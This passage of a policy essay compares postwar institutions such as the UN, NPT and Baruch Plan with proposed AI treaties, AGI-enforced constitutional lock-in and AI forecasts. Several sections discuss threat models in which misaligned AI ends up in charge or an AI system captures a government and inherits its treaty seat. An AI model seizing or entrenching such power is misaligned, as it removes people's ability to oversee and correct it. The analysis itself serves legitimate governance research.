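| IMF and World Bank | The United States remains in both | The 85 per cent rule is unchanged | Still high, since both continue to lend |
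| NPT | 191 parties by the usual count | The 1967 cut-off date is unchanged | Most states still comply, but Iran is in doubt |

The liberal order has done much worse. American alliances, open trade and respect for borders have all weakened since 2016, and in each case the United States or another permanent member of the Security Council did much of the damage. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts overlapping regional orders with weakened universal institutions at the centre, a fair extrapolation from the evidence so far. On that forecast, the postwar settlement would survive but stay rigid and slowly lose relevance.

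### What each answer means for the precedent

If the order is ending, and the formal institutions end with it, the founders secured about eighty years of privilege, which is three times the life of the League and far longer than most national constitutions last. They would also have guarded against the wrong danger, because the amendment rules protect the privileged states from everyone else but do nothing to stop the most powerful founder from withholding its money if it decides that the arrangement no longer serves it.

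If Ikenberry is right, the precedent is stronger than it looked in 2016. The institutions would have outlived both the distribution of power that produced them and the support of their main sponsor, because enough other members found them useful. On Mearsheimer's account, founders can determine who holds a seat for a very long time but not the institution's purposes, which will follow the balance of power. The Security Council offers some support for this, since it has kept its permanent seats while agreement on how to use them has come and gone.

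If Acharya and McFaul are right that the postwar years were never very orderly, there is less durability to explain. The settlement lasted mainly as a division of votes and legal privileges, which survived decades in which the strongest members broke the rules when they had enough reason to. That record is much more encouraging for a founder who only wants to keep a veto than for one who hopes to make a set of values last.

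## Proposals for AI institutions that borrow from the postwar settlement

Several recent proposals for governing AI borrow their structure from the IAEA, the NPT or the founding of the UN. Few are meant to copy the privileges that the UN Charter gave the Security Council's permanent members in 1945, or that the NPT gave states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Some of those privileges return anyway through founding memberships, amendment rules and the date on which a limit starts to apply. All such proposals are modelled on a much older, failed plan for nuclear technology.

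### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, while still the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear technology under a UN monopoly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

The plan began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. They wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries so no country would have a head start if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and give up its bombs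 last.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He left most mining and refining to private industry and promised swift punishment for violators. The United States would give up its Security Council veto on atomic matters if the Soviet Union did the same, though American senators had insisted on the veto at San Francisco a year earlier. But Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. This order gave the Americans what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto", because they could learn what the Soviet Union had and then stop, having given up very little.

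Five days later Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counterproposal. Under it, all states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check that others were not building bombs, and historians doubt that the Soviet government expected the Americans to accept.

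The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan were reasonable enough. A survey would have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants, and *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. The Soviet government also expected the United States to control any UN authority in practice. But Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials were no more committed to international control. They expected their monopoly to last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

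Baruch made the veto his central issue. Acheson and others pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided. In December the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

*You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. When governments later agreed on the NPT, it recognised arsenals that the Baruch Plan would have abolished.

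Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. It might have worked if the two powers had been equally strong, or if the Soviet Union had accepted a junior position. Even then, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet plants to attack. Proposals to put inspectors in American and Chinese data centres face a version of this problem.

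### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and inspectors could track the chips because their supply chain is concentrated. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency that would start regulating at 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a UN treaty with its own monitoring organisation and would start at 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth as much.

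Miotti and Wasil would also allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP only in a shared international laboratory. This resembles Oppenheimer's Atomic Development Authority, and it would require the leading countries to give up a lead they value, as the United States valued its own in 1946.

An AI agency that copied the IAEA's statute would give the leading countries a fairly mild privilege. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology get seats on the IAEA's board, but the board decides each year which countries qualify. Two thirds of the members can amend the statute, and no country has a veto. The IAEA's inspections are a worse model, because under the NPT the five nuclear-weapon states have no general duty to accept them. An AI agency with the same rule would inspect everyone except the countries building the most powerful systems. The proposals in the review mostly avoid this by basing limits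 on the size of a training run, regardless of who carries it out.

Scholefield and colleagues suggest a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. No country would formally have special status. But they report a concern that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then be the main judge of American models, and countries without an institute would have to rely on its findings.

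### Treaties modelled on the NPT

Treaty drafters could copy the NPT's bargain of inspections in return for peaceful technology, but an exact copy for AI would also recognise the countries that had trained a sufficiently powerful system before a cutoff date and forbid all others to train one. Most published proposals would instead limit every country, so they are more like the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

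A limit on computation would need much more frequent revision than a date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If that continued for five years and the limit stayed the same, developers could legally train a model that would have needed 243 times the limit at the start. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the limit at least once a year. The limit would soon be ineffective if it could be changed only under the NPT's amendment rule, which has never produced an amendment.

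### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would stop the development of superintelligence for as long as necessary, perhaps decades.

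The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some leading models had used by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Owners of more than 16 top-end mid-2025 chips (16 are worth about $500,000) must keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. It also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, because the limit on computation would otherwise lose its effect.

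An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs all this. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Training runs that need approval require written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who are present at the site. A university in India or Brazil that wanted to train a model for more than about a week on 16 chips would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments.

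Amendments take effect when the Council's members agree on them. Other parties may suggest changes, but the Council need not adopt them. This protects the two founders better than Article 108 protects the P5, because the P5 need two thirds of UN members to pass an amendment, whereas the United States and China could amend this treaty for every party on their own. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, but either founder could refuse a newcomer, as Britain and the Soviet Union refused Brazil in 1944.

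Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI and that a treaty is easier to adjust if few states have to agree. They also think the consensus rule would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They compare the Council to "the NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA and has 35 members rather than two. Dumbarton Oaks is the better precedent, because the great powers made much the same argument there. As in 1945, the argument is convincing about the need for these countries' consent at the start, but much less convincing about their right to decide every later change.

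The draft handles technical change better than the NPT. Its technical body can propose new limits without an amendment, and its director-general can impose urgent changes for thirty days before the Council has to approve them. A review conference meets every three years.

The draft treaty also creates a cut-off date, because its ban applies only to new training. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect can stay in use, though their owners can't train them much further. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A country whose companies trained such models before the deadline would keep them, while a latecomer could not legally make its own. This repeats the 1967 rule, with the treaty's entry into force as the deadline, but it is weaker because developers have released many of these models for anyone to download. The cut-off also gives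 governments that see the treaty coming a reason to train as much as they can beforehand.

The draft has no end date, and its withdrawal clause borrows the NPT's language about "extraordinary events". But a state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tries to build superintelligence, other states may sabotage or bomb its facilities. Scher and colleagues added these terms partly because North Korea had left the NPT to build weapons. They might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its data centres before leaving.

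The provisions on the use of force are probably the weakest part of the draft. The Council is supposed to review each attack afterwards and can act against a state whose attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the Council decides by consensus, and the articles on disputes and force don't require a member to recuse itself from its own case. The United States or China could therefore attack a third country and block any finding against itself. The UN Charter has the same defect for enforcement, but unlike the draft, it does not authorise individual states to make preventive strikes. Only Council members fund the regular budget, so either country could also leave the institution short of money by withholding its contributions, as the United States has recently done at the UN.

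### A convention to govern an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026, leaves most of the rules to a meeting that would be called when AI progress reached a certain point. It would work as follows:

1. Experts agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion is beginning, such as AI test results, investment and economic data. These are guidelines, and a panel of leading experts decides when the threshold has been crossed.
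2. The United States, having promised this beforehand, pauses its most advanced AI development for one month.
3. Other countries can send delegates to a convention if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts such as stealing American models.
4. The delegates spend the month drafting treaties on AI development and on whatever else a sudden burst of technology might bring. MacAskill's examples include new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.
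5. If a month proves too short, the convention can extend the pause.

The convention is meant to take place after the danger has become obvious but before one country is far ahead of the rest. Delegates could also use better AI than today's to help them deliberate. MacAskill expects that the United States would still be "calling the shots". He compares the plan to the founding of the UN, where he says countries earned membership by joining the Allies and the United States wrote almost all of the Charter. This somewhat overstates the American role, but the comparison should still worry smaller countries. He also expects much of the drafting to happen before the convention meets, as it did before the San Francisco conference. That would give most of the influence to whoever had prepared a text.

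One objection is that the country in the lead has little reason to pause. MacAskill replies that a pause would reduce the risk of theft or a pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders may themselves fear an upheaval that could remove them. He concedes that the plan works only if the leading country is more than a month ahead, and that it would not help if progress took only days or weeks. He also takes seriously the objection that governments should regulate now, but thinks they would lose the benefit of knowing more later. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what happens if no intelligence explosion comes. Governments might neglect slower dangers while waiting for the trigger, or the panel might declare it by mistake. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and says he doesn't currently plan to take it further.

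### The four designs compared

The table's first two rows show what an AI institution would inherit if its founders copied the IAEA's statute or the NPT exactly.

| | Privileged position | Cut-off | Consent needed for change | Leaving | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the IAEA | Board seats for the most advanced countries, chosen yearly | None | Two thirds of members | By written notice | None |
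| Copy of the NPT | States that had the technology in time | A fixed date | A majority, including every privileged state and every party on the inspectors' board | Three months' notice | A decision after 25 years, which can make it permanent |
| MIRI's draft | United States and China | Entry into force, for existing models | United States and China | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | None |
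| MacAskill's convention | United States, then other countries that pause | The panel's declaration | Not specified | Not specified | The meeting lasts a month, but the treaties' terms are not specified |

MacAskill's convention could produce either a flexible set of treaties or a new Article 108, depending on clauses that delegates would have to write in a few weeks. MIRI's draft writes those clauses in advance, but largely in favour of its two founders. Scher and colleagues intend the ban to end once researchers have learned to build superintelligence safely, but the treaty has no test for this. Either founder could therefore keep the ban in force for ever by refusing to agree that the condition had been met.

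### What exists in late 2026

The UN's own AI bodies are much weaker than any of these designs. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country, and it reports on the evidence once a year. The dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss policy. The Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

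Neither body has the permanent seats or vetoes created in 1945, but they also lack the power to issue binding orders. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States, the country whose support matters most, voting against.

Some people want the Assembly to go further. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* presents the requests of an expert panel he chaired for a council of former Assembly presidents. The panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan. It asked for an observatory to give early warning of AGI, a certification system, and a framework convention, which is a treaty that starts with broad aims and adds detailed protocols later. It also asked for a feasibility study of a UN agency, rather than the agency itself, because its members consider AGI far more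 complex to manage than nuclear technology.

Outside the UN, the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI and human rights in 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The best-known commitment between the United States and China is narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement provided for no inspectors and set no limits on building AI, though MIRI's plan treats it as something to build on.

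### Whether to design institutions in advance

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that nearly all work of this kind is misdirected. In his view, researchers treat international agreement as a design problem, when the governments that matter do not want an agreement. The United States can regulate its own companies alone and wants little from other countries on AI. It would distrust anything led by China, and smaller powers have no leverage over either country. Both countries also increasingly guard their models as strategic assets, so inspection would harm their interests even where it is technically possible.

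He adds that governments don't agree on how important AI is, and that each will change its mind faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act started as technical legislation on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important, because senior politicians reopened what officials had agreed. A treaty begun out of concern about jobs or faked videos could fail similarly once governments started to see AI as a national security issue.

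Leicht expects governments to act only after something has gone wrong, through narrow, hurried deals. He cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, signed when Britain could no longer afford a naval arms race and the United States had little need for more warships. He also praises the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as far more effective than many other nonproliferation efforts, under which Israel, India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, though he admits that the Iran deal did not last. The comparison is rather unfair to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which those three countries never joined.

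MIRI replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't". According to its *Summary*, a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding among policymakers might change governments' minds quickly. The *Summary* also sets out smaller steps that could come first, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

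The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Leicht also wants proposals ready "in the drawer" for a crisis. He wants short, separable measures that tired leaders could adopt in the middle of one, while MIRI has drafted a complete system. The postwar record partly supports each side. The Baruch Plan was detailed and ready within a year of Hiroshima, but it failed because neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted what it offered. The UN and the IMF grew out of drafts that officials had prepared during the war, when the leading governments already wanted some kind of institution.

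Leicht's approach has its own danger, which he acknowledges by citing the Treaty of Versailles as an agreement that leaders made badly under pressure. Leaders in a hurry are likely to take whatever text is available, including clauses that nobody has time to debate.

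## Where the comparison with AI fails

A clause that leaders adopt in a hurry does lasting harm only if nobody can change it later. The post-1945 rules were open to change because they relied on people to interpret and enforce them, and people die, rebel, change their minds and stop paying. AI systems could take over that work and hold an institution to its founders' wishes far more tightly than Article 108 of the UN Charter has. But AI is developing faster than the technology of the 1940s, companies own much of it, and inspectors would find it hard to track. Those differences could make an agreement fail sooner.

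### Enforcement by AI

Suppose that a dominant country or alliance wants to keep a constitution in force for ever. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how it could use AGI to do so:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police AIs might have to obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal AIs, and refer unclear cases to the constitutional AGI.
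3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still have the goals they started with.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The comparison is not very reassuring, because in 1791 Madison argued that a national bank was unconstitutional and Hamilton disagreed. A stored judge can recover what the founders meant only if they meant the same thing. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the system could spend a long time beforehand asking them how the rules should apply in awkward cases. Such an exercise would have helped the sponsors of the UN Charter, who discovered only midway through the San Francisco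 conference that they disagreed about what the veto covered.

A freshly loaded AI judge has not had time to drift from its original goals, but it still has to learn the facts, and how it learns them could sway it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore load several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a majority of five would go wrong about once in 100,000 cases. The greater danger is an argument that misleads all the copies in the same way. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep such arguments away from its systems, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. It could then keep incoherent principles indefinitely by preventing anyone from examining them.

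Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if all the military and police AIs on both sides were loyal to it. If either government ordered a breach, its own forces would refuse to carry it out.

| Source of change | Example | How AGI enforcement would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | From 1946 the Security Council did not count abstentions as vetoes | The original AGI rules on what the text means |
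| Ageing leaders | China took up its seat at the IMF in 1980, under leaders who had come to power after Mao's death | The AGI does not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| Revolt | China's communists won the civil war in 1949 and later gained its UN seat | Loyal machines replace soldiers and police who might change sides |
| Defection | North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT | Each country's own forces uphold the treaty |

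Removing ageing might matter less than one would expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. But it also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Removing revolt would probably matter more, since many coups succeed because the army joins in or stands aside. The population could still change the system by voting, if the founders had allowed it.

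None of the postwar institutions had anything like the enforcement power that AGI could provide. The Security Council never got the forces promised in Article 43, and the IMF could do little when its largest members abandoned fixed exchange rates. An AGI-enforced institution could therefore do much better than those of 1945 on survival, rigidity and relevance.

All of this depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of it, in which the AI has roughly human ability, the methods can be slow and expensive, and the goals need to be only approximately right. The outlook for more powerful systems is worse. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence,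 according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). If alignment fails, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so founders could not fall back on human enforcement. They are more confident that an institution could preserve its founding values or fight off attackers than that it could rule out every source of drift. They argue only that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

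### Using power to get more time

Founders would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure a further 20 years, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build an AGI-enforced constitution, and he thinks it is probably already possible to pass that point.

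Even if each period is twice as long as the last, the leaders have a chance of keeping power for ever only if the risk in each period also falls. Suppose they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, however long it was. They would have a 35 per cent chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, or 10,230 years, but no chance of keeping it for ever. If the risk halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

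The IMF offers a mild postwar parallel, since its members raised the threshold for amending its rules in time to save the American veto. But the United States could not use its votes to stop other economies from catching up. A country that led in AI might be able to protect the lead itself, for example by sabotaging its rivals' projects, which would make its privileges much safer.

### How fast power moves

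By common estimates, the United States produced between a third and a half of the world's output at the end of the war, compared with about 26 per cent in 2024. Even on the highest estimate, its share fell by less than a third of a percentage point a year on average, a pace that institutions with slow amendment procedures could tolerate.

People who study AI discuss leads of months, which could matter a great deal if AI began to automate AI research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a feedback loop that might produce ten years of progress in six months, though he doubts that it will happen soon. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests that a lead of a few months could effectively become a lead of several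 centuries.

Forecasters disagreed in late 2026 about how soon AI will match or surpass top human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

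The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion by the same date above 50 per cent.

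The UN Charter took effect 14 months after the Dumbarton Oaks conference opened. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, governments that began negotiating in December 2026 might not have that long. On Erdil's median forecast, they would have time to found an institution and review it twice on the IMF's five-year schedule.

Rapid AI progress would probably make an institution that depends on human procedures less durable. The IMF's 2010 reform took about five years to come into force, and at Erdil's hypothetical rate AI would produce a century of progress in that time. Voting shares that looked fair at the founding could be badly outdated within a year. But rapid progress might also leave one country so far ahead that nobody could make it renegotiate. MacAskill expects technological upheaval to fade eventually, as fewer discoveries remain. An institution founded at the end of an intelligence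 explosion could therefore last much longer than one founded at the beginning.

### Seats for companies and captured governments

No company owned an atomic bomb in 1945. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the US government owned both the plant and the plutonium. Today companies own the most advanced AI models and employ most of the people who know how to build them.

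Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it in effect governed the world. It regards a company-run project as the least likely to get that far, because the company's own government has much more force, can monitor its work and can take it over. A takeover would put a government in charge, but perhaps through a rushed arrangement that gave other countries no say. If the government didn't step in, the chief executive might control the AGI, possibly by ignoring the board. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders. Corporate governance wasn't designed to restrain political power, and its ability to do so is untested.

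A company would also be an awkward holder of a permanent seat. China's and Russia's seats passed to governments that controlled most of the same territory as their predecessors, so other states could identify the successor. A company can merge with a rival, sell itself to a foreign buyer or go bankrupt, and its models, chips and staff might end up in different organisations. If the seat stayed with the legal entity, anyone could gain a veto by buying enough shares. If the company's government nationalised it, that government might end up with two seats. The institution's founders could forbid any transfer of the seat, but then a bankruptcy would increase the power of the remaining members.

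Giving seats only to states, as MIRI's draft does, avoids these problems, but governments would then be making promises about systems they did not build and might not fully understand. The strongest permanent members of 1945 commanded the armies that justified their seats, so they could at least keep their promises.

A faction or an AI system that captured a government might also inherit its seat. The General Assembly seated Beijing because enough members accepted that it governed China, without requiring that it had come to power lawfully. Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Diplomats can refuse to recognise a new regime, as many did with Beijing for two decades, but an AGI-enforced treaty would need to define a legitimate government in its text from the start. Without that definition,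 it might go on protecting the rights of whoever had seized power.

Forethought proposes reducing this danger by having several governments share control of the first AGI project, so that if one turned authoritarian the others could resist it. It would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain control by rapidly increasing its population with digital citizens or artificial wombs. Forethought admits that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate, which is already China's complaint about the IMF.

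On balance, the role of companies makes AI institutions less durable than those of 1945, because companies can change owners faster than states change. But a capture could make the institutions more durable if the new rulers used AI enforcement to stay in power.

### What inspectors can count

IAEA inspectors account for material they can weigh. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and a country needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce that plutonium. An AI model's weights, by contrast, are a file that fits on a few hard drives. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so inspectors could count every chip in a country and still not know which models it had.

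A stolen AI model could also be put to use sooner than a stolen bomb design. Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but it took four years to test one, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. A government that stole a finished model could start using it almost at once if it already had enough chips. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train an automated AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure both.

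Computing power is easier to inspect than model weights, but ordinary businesses use the same chips, and any limit on computing power would need frequent revision. The NPT also had an unusually clear test for which states belonged to its privileged class, because a nuclear explosion is difficult to conceal. A training run produces no such public evidence, so a cut-off date for AI would lead to more disputes.

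An AGI-enforced treaty would require even more of inspectors. Each country would have to confirm that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty and that no hidden ones existed. MacAskill expects advances in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, to make checking loyalty possible in principle. Ruling out hidden AIs looks like the problem the Baruch Plan faced, because a search thorough enough to find a secret army would also expose the ordinary one. AI inspectors might help, since both sides could agree to erase the inspectors' memories after each visit, but both sides would first have to trust them.

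Until governments can solve these problems, a treaty limiting AI is likely to be more fragile than the NPT, because each party will suspect the others of cheating. If they did solve them, the tools they used would also make AGI enforcement possible, and the treaty could become far harder to escape than any signed after 1945.

### A race instead of a victory

The founders of the UN knew who was winning the war. Germany surrendered two weeks after the San Francisco conference opened, and few people doubted that Japan would lose. The largest powers were still allies and could write the existing ranking of powers into the UN's rules.

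Governments negotiating over AI in 2026 would also be competing with one another. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", as Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. A government that believes this has little reason to limit itself while it thinks it is ahead, and one that is behind will suspect that any agreement would keep it there. The Baruch Plan, which failed when only one side had the bomb and the other was racing to build one, matches these conditions more closely than the Charter does.

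Uncertainty about who will win could also help by giving each side a reason to accept limits on the eventual winner. Karnofsky suggests that fear of losing everything might lead the major powers to divide up the galaxy and promise never to attack one another's share. They would still have to trust the winner to keep its promise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that rivals jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This might make a fragile truce last, but the rivals would have to cooperate closely when they trust each other least. In Patel's summary of their discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that if Americans think they will need a global treaty, they should stop antagonising China.

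An agreement made during the AI race would probably be less durable than the UN Charter, since any country that pulled ahead would want to revise it. An agreement made after the race might last longer, but it need not resemble the UN. In 1945 several great powers needed one another's consent, and the veto protected them. If one country won the AI race, it could write a constitution without the others' consent and give them no veto.

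### Doubts about lasting lock-in

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal AI would lead to permanent institutions. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values. Software doesn't age either, yet he says it "consistently rots". Immortality also doesn't by itself give anyone control, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks a takeover would require something like a single AI's abilities growing explosively until it surpassed everyone else, known as "foom", and he considers this unlikely.

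The comparison with firms and cities is fairly weak, because their members come and go, while an AGI-enforced institution could reload its original judge. The comparison with software is stronger, because programs often fail when their surroundings change and they don't, and reloading the original does not fix that. Article 23 of the UN Charter still names two states that no longer hold seats, but this does little harm because diplomats quietly work around it. An AGI that enforced an equally outdated clause to the letter could do much more damage.

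An institution that stopped all change to avoid this problem would risk falling behind its rivals. Karnofsky expects technology to reduce most sources of instability, including death, natural disasters and the difficulty of controlling a large population. But competition between societies may remain, since advanced governments could still attack one another. That competition might end if one power became dominant, if the powers divided up territory and kept to the agreement, or if defence became much easier than attack. Permanent lock-in therefore needs one of these conditions as well as loyal AI. Even a power that dominated Earth might eventually face competition from aliens, which Hanson expects in about a billion years.

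Hanson also thinks that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* (2022) favours limits on competition between countries, so that no one set of values takes over before humanity has had time to reflect. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to impose such limits could lock in values itself. The warning applies to AI agencies too, because a body that can stop every country from building superintelligence has much of the power it would need to stop other kinds of change.

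Another objection concerns pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already classed AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, despite their enormous effects, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

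Diplomacy has similar delays. The permanent members took 21 months to ratify the enlargement of the Security Council, and better drafting tools would not have made the US Senate act faster. Enforcement by AGI would face an even larger obstacle, because governments would have to hand their armies and police over to machines that might disobey them. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the postwar settlement is a better guide to AI institutions than people who expect an intelligence explosion believe. People would go on enforcing the rules, and governments would have time to reinterpret them or build alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

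Their argument is strongest for treaties and public services, which need the consent of many people. It is weaker for AI research, which a company can automate with little help from outsiders. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress nevertheless suggests that AI is already speeding up research. AI could therefore advance quickly inside a few companies while governments adapt at their usual pace. An institution founded then would face shifts in power every few months but still take years to amend its rules.

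## Temporary or permanent: the choice facing founders of AI institutions

Founders can make a treaty temporary if power might shift faster than governments can amend it. Such an interim agreement sets a date by which its members must renegotiate it. The best example is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes. In 1973 it accepted a new agreement that capped its share at 40 per cent, whereas the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have given up no comparable power.

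### Intelsat

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy promised a global satellite network. The American telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network, which would mainly have linked the United States with Europe. Kennedy's government wanted to reach poorer countries too, to compete with the Soviet Union for influence. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a system with other countries.

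William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The Americans kept the talks small by leaving out the UN and developing countries, which they expected to insist on one vote per country. They negotiated instead with western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The two sides signed in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

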